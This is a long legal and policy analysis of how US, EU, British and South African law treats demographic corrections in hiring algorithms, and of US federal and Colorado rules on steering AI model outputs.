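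### Changing the test after seeing the results

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. No Black candidate scored high enough to fill any of the vacancies then open for lieutenant or captain. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had hoped for promotion then sued the city.

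In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that the city had rejected the exam because of the candidates' race, which is disparate treatment. An employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low pass rate for Black candidates wasn't enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exam wasn't job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative.

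This limits what an employer can do with the four-fifths rule. The firm's overall ratio of 0.67 justifies investigating its requirements and software, but it doesn't entitle the firm to discard a finished ranking. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A firm that compares models using old files is in a much better legal position than one that scores this year's applicants, dislikes the result and switches to another model.

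### Admissions and majority-group plaintiffs

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended the use of race as a factor in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and on Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. It objected that the universities had no measurable goals or end point and used crude categories such as "Asian", which combines South and East Asian students.

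The ruling didn't interpret Title VII or overturn *Weber* and *Johnson*. But Title VI and Title VII have similar wording, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion, so a court could apply the same reasoning to private employers. A hiring tool with a target for each racial group would also face the objection about categories.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that plaintiffs from majority groups must produce extra evidence that their employer is the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said she had lost a promotion and then her position to gay colleagues, and her appeals court had applied the rule to her case. The decision makes it easier for men and white applicants to challenge a corrective skew, but the Court didn't rule that such a skew is always illegal.

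### Ranking the corrections by legal risk

None of these cases involved AI, so the order in the table is an inference from how the Supreme Court has treated human decisions.

| Correction | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach open to everyone | Low | Every applicant faces the same standard |
| Choosing among equally accurate models before use | Fairly low, but disputed | The chosen model applies one rule to everyone |
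| Reweighting training records | Moderate | The finished model can ignore sex, but the weights depend on it |
| Re-ranking to meet a target | High | An applicant's sex can change their own place |
| Separate cut-offs or bonus points | Very high | The 1991 ban describes them |

Outreach becomes riskier when it excludes people, such as by showing an advert only to women. Even outreach open to everyone has attracted federal attention. In July 2025, the Attorney General warned recipients of federal money against recruiting in particular places or institutions chosen mainly for their racial make-up.

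Choosing the model that selects 19 women over an equally accurate one that selects 15 fits the third step of a disparate impact case, in which an employer can lose for refusing such an alternative. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites a 2026 voting rights case and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy. A dissent isn't law, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the Office's own account of the third step. A firm could be liable for disparate impact if it refused the better model, but would be liable for disparate treatment if it chose that model for its effect on racial balance.

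Reweighting is harder to classify. If the finished model never learns an applicant's sex, the firm can argue that it designed a fair test in advance. A rejected man could reply that the firm chose the weights to equalise men's and women's success rates, which is race-norming at an earlier stage. The firm's answer will be stronger if it can show that its managers underrated women than if it only assumed that equal rates were right.

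Re-ranking is riskier because the rule that moves a woman up the list refers to her sex. *Johnson* offers some protection if the employer has a temporary plan based on a manifest imbalance. But the agency in that case weighed sex alongside other factors, whereas a re-ranking rule makes sex decisive whenever a group falls below its minimum. A court could also find that reordering the list alters the results of a test.

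### Is designing with race in mind disparate treatment?

Legal scholars began debating these methods before the *Harvard* ruling. In "Measuring Algorithmic Fairness" (2020), Deborah Hellman defended some uses of race inside a model. Her argument can be adapted to sex and hiring. Suppose gaps in a CV predict poor performance for men but not for women, who more often took time off to care for children. A model that knows an applicant's sex could ignore the gaps in women's CVs. Hellman argues that using a characteristic to decide which other information is relevant need not be disparate treatment. In hiring, however, a man and a woman with identical CVs would get different scores, which is hard to reconcile with the 1991 ban.

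Pauline Kim's "Race-Aware Algorithms" (2022) avoids much of this difficulty by separating the design of a model from its treatment of individuals. She argues that lawyers are too quick to call every race-conscious step affirmative action. A developer who checks whether the data underrepresent Black applicants, or whether a model makes more mistakes about them, is often just removing unfairness and needs no special justification. A rejected applicant also can't claim they were entitled to succeed under the one correct model, because a developer always chooses among many reasonable ones.

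Someone who compares the new model with the old one will see men losing interviews. Kim asks why the old model should be the baseline if it was only one of several that the firm could have built, and perhaps a biased one. Her argument is convincing for choices made before anyone applies, and it matches what the Court said in *Ricci* about designing tests. It is less helpful to a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it selects a predetermined share of each race.

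Jason Bent accepted the label of affirmative action in "Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?" (2020), but argued that *Weber* and *Johnson* leave room for it. He thought some fairness constraints could survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores, especially if developers used formally race-neutral methods. His defence is now weaker because it depends on two old precedents that the present Court might not follow.

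Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were more pessimistic in "Affirmative Algorithms" (2020). They warned that courts would probably treat common fairness methods as affirmative action, and had already disapproved of giving race a fixed numerical weight in admissions cases. They looked instead to government contracting cases, where courts had allowed numerical preferences to remedy discrimination that the public body was responsible for. A developer following this approach would have to estimate how much of a disparity the organisation had caused and correct only that part. This is difficult, as it is under Fazelpour and Lipton's similar moral standard, because an employer rarely knows how much of a gap it caused.

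### The federal retreat from disparate impact

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on how employers should assess the impact of AI tools. That September, it told staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, which left the applicants to sue on their own.

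The Office of Legal Counsel gave a constitutional argument for this policy on 9 June 2026. It reasoned that fear of disparate impact lawsuits pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that the government may not do indirectly what it is forbidden to do directly. It would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary.

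This would make it very hard to challenge an uncorrected hiring tool. A supplier would need to show only a plausible connection between its scores and the job, while the applicant would have to prove that another tool worked just as well at no greater cost. Former EEOC leaders replied that since 1964 the statute has banned practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of intent. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a summary of the dispute by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports their concern that employers would use AI tools without validating them. The former officials also noted that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote alone. They are right that the majority in *Ricci* tried to reconcile the two duties, but the majority expressly left the constitutional question open.

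At the end of June, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers who had followed them in good faith could use that as a defence until the withdrawal took effect on 6 July, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The EEOC cited *Ames* in support, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted, although that case was about the evidence plaintiffs need, not affirmative action plans. Only the Supreme Court can overturn *Weber* and *Johnson*. The Office of Legal Counsel didn't claim that they were no longer good law, but it would allow preferences based on race only to remedy specific past discrimination, a stricter condition than a manifest imbalance.

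The withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, has moved more slowly. The proposal went to the White House for review in October 2026 (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), and the government projected in its agenda that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has said that other agencies could still apply the Guidelines. Also in October 2026, the EEOC voted to drop its guidance on the use of criminal records in hiring (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

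The EEOC may also stop collecting some of the figures that people use as baselines. Since 1966 it has required larger employers to report the sex and race of their workers in ten broad job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The commission argued that the reports are unnecessary and might encourage discrimination. Without them, it would be harder for an employer or a rejected applicant to show that women are unusually scarce in the employer's engineering jobs.

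An employer in 2026 is therefore less likely to face a federal lawsuit over a hiring tool that disadvantages women than over a correction that disadvantages men. This results from a change in enforcement policy, which a later administration could reverse.

### Private and state claims

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and applicants can still sue under Title VII. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes the opinion as binding only the EEOC, which had asked for it. The opinion doesn't cover age discrimination, because courts applying the Constitution review age classifications less strictly than racial ones.

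Age is central to the best-known lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If that argument succeeds, both suppliers and employers could be liable for the effects of hiring software. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, before the change in policy.

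In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* reports that she found they had enough in common because Workday's AI had allegedly scored, sorted, ranked or screened them all. Workday replied that the age law doesn't give job applicants a disparate impact claim. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reported, but Lin rejected it. In June 2026 she let claims under California law continue, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

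More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject proposed classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, that its customers chose which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

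Workday also points out that plaintiffs described the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence in its favour, since most applications end in rejection or silence, and a disparity would appear only in the rates. Nobody has calculated those rates by age because the data Workday handed over don't include applicants' ages. The experiment in which people followed a biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time also weakens Workday's argument that recruiters make the decisions.

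The case concerns harm from an allegedly skewed tool, not from a correction, and Lin hasn't decided whether Workday discriminated. But if suppliers can be liable as agents, a supplier that re-ranks candidates by sex could face the same kind of lawsuit from men, so it couldn't safely leave it to its customers to check whether the correction is legal.

State and city laws add further duties. Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City requires an independent audit of certain hiring tools each year. Employers must publish each group's selection rate or scoring rate as a fraction of the highest group's, but the law sets no minimum that a tool has to reach. The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 a day for a violation, though a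 state audit in December 2025 found weak enforcement. California's regulations make an employer's testing for bias relevant evidence when somebody sues, so an employer there has a reason to measure its tool even if the federal government has lost interest. (Colorado's AI law has met an equal protection challenge.)

A state can't authorise what Title VII forbids. If an engineering firm in California finds that its software selects women at a lower rate than men, state law may require it to act, but it still can't set a lower cut-off for women. It can drop a requirement that the job doesn't need or, before the next round of applications, switch to a version of the software that predicts performance equally well and has less adverse impact on women.

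## Checking a hiring correction against the law in Europe, Britain and South Africa

Suppose the engineering firm opens offices in Germany, Britain and South Africa and uses the same re-ranking tool in all of them. The tool aims for 40% women on every ten-person interview list. In the earlier example, it gave the last place to a woman with 70 points and dropped a man with 79. In the US, he could sue because his sex decided the outcome. He would also have a good case in Germany and Britain, although a gentler version of the tool could be lawful there. In South Africa, the firm must pursue numerical targets for women and other groups, and the swap might help it meet them.

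### Equally qualified candidates in the EU

European lawyers call a permitted preference "positive action." EU law lets member states allow it but doesn't require them to, so a German firm also needs a basis in German law. Germany's equal treatment act provides one. The European Court of Justice set the limits on positive action when it ruled on disputes over public jobs.

A 1990 law in Bremen gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts in a pay grade. Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann worked for the city's parks department, and both wanted to become section manager. According to Brems (1995), in *Case Law*, management chose Kalanke but had to give Glissmann priority after the staff committee objected. The European Court of Justice sided with Kalanke in *Case C-450/93* (1995). It held that "absolute and unconditional priority" for women went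 beyond equal opportunity and imposed equal representation.

Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the Court accepted a similar rule for promoting teachers, this time with an exception for reasons specific to the male candidate. The judges observed that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of prejudice, so equal qualifications don't guarantee equal chances. But the employer had to assess each candidate individually, and could not give the woman priority if the man's circumstances outweighed it. Eurofound's *ECJ rules that law on priority for women in promotions conforms* (1997) also stresses that the rule was lawful only on certain conditions.

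*Badeck* (2000) concerned a law in the state of Hesse that set binding targets for women in public jobs. According to the official summary on Lexploria, the Court again allowed priority for women over equally qualified men, provided that the candidates' personal situations were assessed objectively. For some academic posts, Hesse based its minimum on the share of women among graduates and students in each subject. The Court approved this baseline because it reflected how many women had the training. It is much closer to the qualified pool than Bremen's baseline of half the staff.

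The last case came from Sweden, where a university appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist to a professorship over the better-qualified Leif Anderson. Swedish rules required this preference for certain posts unless the gap in qualifications was so large that the appointment would not be objective. In *Abrahamsson* (Case C-407/98, 2000), the Court rejected the rule despite that limit. It would accept a preference only between candidates whose merits were equal or "substantially equivalent".

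### Can a fixed rule assess an individual?

The firm's tool fails this standard in how it fills the tenth place. It never checks how far apart the two candidates' scores are, so it would have made the same swap even if the woman had scored 40.

The firm could tell the software to prefer a woman only when the scores are nearly tied. On this list, that would change who gets an interview only if the software treated a nine-point gap as a tie. Doing so might be defensible if the firm could show that its scores are too imprecise to separate 79 from 70, but it would then have to explain why it relies on the same scores for the rest of the ranking.

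Even in a true tie, software that always picks the woman does what Bremen's law required. Programmers could add exceptions, and some of Hesse's were fixed in advance, such as those for severely disabled candidates and the long-term unemployed. But *Marschall* requires the employer to consider everything specific to the individual man, and software can consider only what is in his file. The Court hasn't ruled on re-ranking software, but a fixed rule probably can't meet this test by itself. It would be safer to have the software flag ties and a person decide them and record the reasons. That person would have to exercise real judgement, though, and people often defer to a hiring tool's recommendations.

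The firm might argue that the tool only selects people for interviews. In *Badeck* the Court accepted a guarantee of interviews for qualified women in fields where they were scarce, reasoning that an interview is only a chance at a job. However, the ruling again refers to candidates with equal qualifications, so it's unclear whether a woman with 70 points may displace a man with 79. The firm could avoid the problem by interviewing twelve people instead of ten, because the woman has the twelfth-highest score and would get an interview without any preference.

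### Sensitive data and the AI Act

To find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group, the firm has to know applicants' ethnicity. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, sexual orientation and some other matters. Sex isn't on the restricted list, so the firm can count women under the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the AI Act created an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, including hiring software, use the restricted data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that people often overlook this right because they think of the Act as a set of burdens.

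The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and moved its content to a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers employers that use a high-risk system, as well as providers and users of other AI systems, so the developer of an image generator could use it too. These added groups can use it only if the suspected bias is serious, for instance likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and the article doesn't oblige them to look for such bias.

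The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk hiring tools, including the duty to examine training data for bias, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, suppliers may use sensitive data to look for bias, but the AI Act doesn't require them to look. A tool already on the market by that date won't be subject to the duties unless its design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Ordinary discrimination law applies throughout.

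Anyone relying on Article 4a must meet six conditions. For example, they may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, must give no other party access to the sensitive data, and must delete them once the bias is corrected. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into a checklist, with questions such as whether the system logs every deletion. In a recruitment example, *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that an employer who collected data on ethnicity to correct a bias and then used them for something else would violate both the AI Act and the GDPR.

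These conditions suit a test or a round of retraining, after which the firm can delete the data, but not re-ranking by ethnicity, because the tool would need to know every new applicant's group for as long as the firm used it. Permission to use the data also doesn't include permission to prefer anyone, so the limits set in the cases from *Kalanke* to *Abrahamsson* still apply. The Act doesn't define bias or name a reference distribution, so the firm has to decide what it is correcting towards.

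### Britain's tie-break and the Cheshire police

British law divides positive action between two sections of the Equality Act 2010. Section 158 covers general measures such as outreach, mentoring and reserved places on training courses. The official code of practice also lists targets, so the firm may aim for 40% women. The firm must reasonably think that women are disadvantaged, have different needs or participate too little, and its measures must be proportionate.

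Section 159 governs who gets the job. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other. The preference must be proportionate, and the employer must not have a policy of favouring the group. (Disability is different, because British law lets employers favour disabled applicants outright.)

The first test of section 159 was *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*, which an employment tribunal decided in February 2019. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, had applied to become a constable in 2017 and didn't get a place. Of 675 applicants, 127 passed the final interview, and the force had 85 places in its next intakes. It declared all 127 equal and gave priority to those who were female, from an ethnic minority, LGBT or disabled. People who already worked for the force came next, and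 the remaining places went to those with the highest scores from an earlier assessment centre.

The tribunal found it a fallacy to call 127 people equal. The interviewers had collected detailed evidence about each candidate, and had noted that one who passed was not ready for the role. The force had also ranked the last group by score, which showed that it didn't believe they were all equal. The tribunal concluded that the pass mark was artificially low, that the preference amounted to a policy, and that Furlong would have got the job without it. It also found the measure disproportionate, partly because gentler measures were already working. Between 2015 and 2018, the share of officers from ethnic minorities had risen from 0.61% to 1.46%, and the share of women from 29% to 33%.

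The two sides also disagreed about the baseline. Furlong's lawyers wanted to ask whether too few women were being appointed after the interview, while the force wanted to ask whether too few were serving as constables.

| Group | Women |
|---|---|
| Cheshire police officers | 32% |
| Applicants in this round | 34% |
| Candidates who passed the interview | 39% |
| Population of Cheshire | 51% |

Women did better than men in this round, so on Furlong's baseline the force would have struggled to show any under-representation. The tribunal chose the force's baseline and accepted that the force could reasonably think women's participation was too low. The force still lost because of how it chose between candidates.

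A hiring tool that reduces its scores to pass or fail and then fills the places by group would repeat Cheshire's mistake. It would also leave clear evidence, because the firm would still have the scores it had ignored. Re-ranking keeps the scores but overrides them. Under government guidance that the tribunal quoted, an employer may use group membership to break a genuine tie for the last place on a shortlist. The guidance also warns that with a pass mark of 70%, candidates with 71% and 91% are generally not of equal merit. The firm's scores of 70 and 79 are closer, but the tool didn't treat them as a tie. A rule that runs automatically on every list also looks very much like a policy. The guidance does allow an employer to be routinely prepared to use the tie-break, so software that flagged ties for a person to decide would be easier to defend.

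Tribunal rulings like this one don't bind other tribunals, but a later case had a similar outcome. Baker McKenzie's *Promotion of minority ethnic employee without any competitive process was unlawful* describes how Thames Valley Police gave a detective inspector's job to a sergeant from an ethnic minority without letting anyone else apply. Three white officers sued and won.

### South Africa's statutory targets

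Under apartheid, South African law reserved many skilled jobs for white people. The constitution adopted afterwards expressly permits measures to advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination, and the Employment Equity Act of 1998 requires larger employers to take such measures. White people still hold 61.1% of top management jobs, according to The Citizen's *‘Time for meaningful change is now,’ says labour minister*.

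Employers used to set their own numerical goals. Since January 2025, section 15A of the Act has let the labour minister set targets for whole sectors, and in April that year the minister published five-year targets for 18 sectors, which apply to employers with at least 50 workers. The South African Government's *Minister Nomakhosazana Meth welcomes Constitutional Court dismissal of Part A* (2026) lists the groups meant to benefit: Africans, Coloureds (the official term for a community of largely mixed ancestry), Indians, women of every race and people with disabilities. Each employer sets its own annual targets but must align them with those for its sector. An employer needs a certificate of compliance to win state contracts, though it can justify missing a target.

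The usual reference distribution is the economically active population, meaning people of working age who have a job or are looking for one. Bizcommunity's *EE reporting falls while workplace transformation stalls at top levels* reports that white people's share of top management is up to seven times their share of this population. The baseline leaves out children and pensioners, but it is still far broader than the pool of qualified engineers. The Act partly makes up for this by counting anyone who could learn the job within a reasonable time as suitably qualified. The baseline can also preserve past injustice. If discrimination has led people to give up looking for work, they no longer count as economically active, and their group's share shrinks.

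The choice between national and regional figures has been just as contentious. Coloured people are less than a tenth of South Africa's population but more than 40% of the Western Cape's. The prison service used only national figures there, which made Coloured staff look over-represented, and it denied some of them promotions as a result. In *Solidarity v Department of Correctional Services* (2016), the Constitutional Court held that the service should have considered regional figures too.

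As used in the firm's South African office, the tool resembles a practice the courts have upheld. In *Eskom Holdings Soc Ltd (Peaking Power Station) v Solidarity obo Erasmus* (2025), the Labour Appeal Court found that the state electricity company could favour under-represented groups when shortlisting. Bizcommunity's *LAC overturns ruling in Eskom racial discrimination case* explains that the Act forbids an absolute barrier against anyone, and that Eskom hadn't excluded white men altogether. The firm's tool doesn't exclude men either, since it reserves at least six of the ten places for them.

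But South African courts also object to automatic preference. Bowmans' *Labour Court warns against rigid application of employment equity targets* (2026) describes a ruling against the prison service, which had turned down a woman its selection panel had strongly recommended. The court said employers must consider merit and the panel's advice, and not apply numerical goals mechanically. In *SA court issues guidance on affirmative action*, Cloete (2026) reports that the Labour Appeal Court found unlawful discrimination where a provincial agency had chosen a less qualified woman over a man. An employer with a duty to pursue a target can therefore break the law in pursuing it, and the firm would still need somebody to review the swap between 79 and 70.

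The tool also accounts only for sex, a fault that wouldn't matter in a country with targets for women alone. The man with 79 points could be African, and the woman with 70 points could be white. Both belong to groups that the Act is meant to advance, but if white women are already well represented among the firm's engineers, the swap would move the firm away from its racial targets.

The Democratic Alliance, a political party, argued in the High Court in May 2025 that the targets discriminate unfairly, especially against Coloured and Indian people in provinces where those groups are large, as Legalbrief's *Judgment reserved in employment equity case* reports. The court reserved judgment. An employers' association, NEASA, and the business group Sakeliga asked for a temporary halt to the targets and lost in every court up to the Constitutional Court, which dismissed their application on 22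 May 2026 without expressing an opinion on whether section 15A is constitutional. That question was then still pending in the High Court. If the challengers win, larger employers will still need equity plans under the older parts of the Act, but they could go back to setting their own targets.

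## Checking US rules on steering model outputs

South Africa's government sets targets that employers must pursue. The US federal government has moved in the opposite direction. Since July 2025, it has treated some corrective skews in model outputs as product faults, even if nobody loses a job because of them. Its purchasing rules restrict which language models federal agencies may buy, and a proposed policy would treat developers who steer a model without disclosing it as deceiving their customers. Both are based on the assumption that a model has an accurate or neutral output from which a developer can depart.

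### What federal agencies may buy

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, cites Gemini's historical pictures as a warning. It sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to state uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

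The truth-seeking condition covers a question about who signed the Declaration of Independence, but not a request for a story about an engineer. The neutrality condition could cover both. A developer who aims to make the engineer a woman in 40 of every 100 such stories would violate the neutrality condition if that target is an ideological judgement. The order strongly suggests that it is, because its description of "diversity, equity and inclusion" in AI includes manipulating how a race or sex is represented in outputs, which is close to a definition of corrective skew.

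But the order doesn't specify a reference distribution. If a model's stories almost never feature a female engineer because its training text rarely did, the developer hasn't intentionally encoded anything and seems to comply. In practice, the word "intentionally" makes the uncorrected model the baseline, which is the presumption Sunstein attacked.

The White House budget director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to put the two conditions into contracts. This memorandum, M-26-04, requires agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

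- its policy on acceptable use
- a card summarising the model, the system or the data, typically with the training process, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, bias test results, and an account of any training that affected how factual the answers are. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any non-federal government, so a vendor that had adjusted its model for Colorado or the EU would have to say so. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable.

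These disclosures would expose some corrections better than others. OpenAI put its rule giving each descent an equal share in ChatGPT's instructions, where an agency that asked for the system prompt would have found it. If a developer trains the same preference into the weights, the agency has to rely on the vendor's description of the training. The memorandum's example of a bias test uses paired prompts on political topics, much like Anthropic's test of even-handedness, and wouldn't reveal how many engineers in a model's stories are women.

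If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The rules exempt national security systems, and agencies need to apply them to image generators only "where practicable". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. But the memorandum doesn't require them to publish those reports or the vendors' disclosures, so outsiders have little way to check what an agency counts as a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

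A buyer can normally specify what it wants, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to somebody else. The order therefore doesn't directly control what a company offers the public. But maintaining two versions of a model costs money, so a company might give everyone the version it built for the government.

### Colorado's exemption for redressing discrimination

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, a law on AI used for important decisions such as hiring, lending and university admissions. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, so it covered both kinds of discrimination that Title VII prohibits.

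The definition in Colorado's AI law exempted the use of AI solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exemption would have covered the engineering firm's search for more female applicants, but not a tool that moved women up the list after they applied. It might also have covered software that showed the job advert mainly to women, which is harder to defend because men would lose the chance to see it.

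Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the law would make developers abandon objective truth-seeking to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, and that the exemption gave legal approval to discrimination.

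On 24 April the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that President Trump had ordered a task force the previous December to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by excusing discrimination intended to advance diversity. In its complaint, the department predicted that companies facing liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

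Two months later, the Office of Legal Counsel used similar reasoning against disparate impact under Title VII. The prediction is plausible, because a company that fears being sued over unequal numbers has a reason to equalise them. But the definition covered only *unlawful* impact, so an employer could have complied without a quota, either by justifying its requirements, as under Title VII, or by dropping an unnecessary one for everyone.

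The strength of the objection to the exemption depends on how companies would have used it. An extra recruitment visit to a women's engineering society doesn't stop any man from applying. But if software withholds an advert from men, the state is excusing treatment that it would punish if the advert were withheld from women, which makes the department's argument much stronger. The court hasn't ruled on either argument.

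On 27 April the court granted a joint request to pause the case. The order bars Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. The original law had been due to take effect on 30 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

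### A replacement without a baseline

Colorado's governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It omits both the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the exemption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the law covers software that materially influences a decision about something like a job, a home or a loan, but excludes trivial and clerical uses.

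The engineering firm would have to give notice that it uses such software. After rejecting an applicant, it would have to describe the decision in plain language, including the software's role. The applicant could ask how to correct wrong facts about herself, but not how to correct a score or a prediction. The law also provides for human review.

The firm could meet the notice and correction duties without comparing men's and women's results. A rejected woman would learn that software had influenced the decision, but not that it selected 25% of qualified women and 30% of qualified men. The new law avoids the dispute over the baseline, and it gives her less help in showing that the software is skewed. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the firm.

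Colorado is still working out the details. Its Department of Law issued interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also objected to the short preparation time.

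xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to request its injunction, and the court's docket showed no request by mid-November. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. If the April order remains in place, the law could therefore take effect in January while its only enforcer is unable to act on violations.

### When does steering become deception?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, may soon apply a much broader rule, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when a state requires companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) describes the order as part of a longer campaign against state AI laws. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on enforcing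 such laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it from a bill.

The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it released on 1 July 2026. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the draft as a proposal on 7 July. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a note by the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. It can still influence companies because it indicates what the FTC might sue over.

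The draft's argument starts with advertising. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It concludes from such claims that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for true and accurate outputs. It adds that more than 90% of users don't check the answers further, citing a Forbes column about Anthropic's research.

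The FTC then applies the test for deception it has used since 1984. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably about something important enough to affect their decisions. A company could be deceiving people under this test if it advertises accuracy but secretly trains its model to put another aim first. One of the FTC's examples is a model whose developers train it, without telling users, to correct what they consider "historical injustices" in the facts.

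The draft doesn't treat ordinary errors caused by a model's technical limits, such as an invented court case, as deceptive on their own. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that the FTC also accepts that systems balance accuracy with aims such as brevity and clarity, and that users may deliberately ask for inaccurate content, such as fiction.

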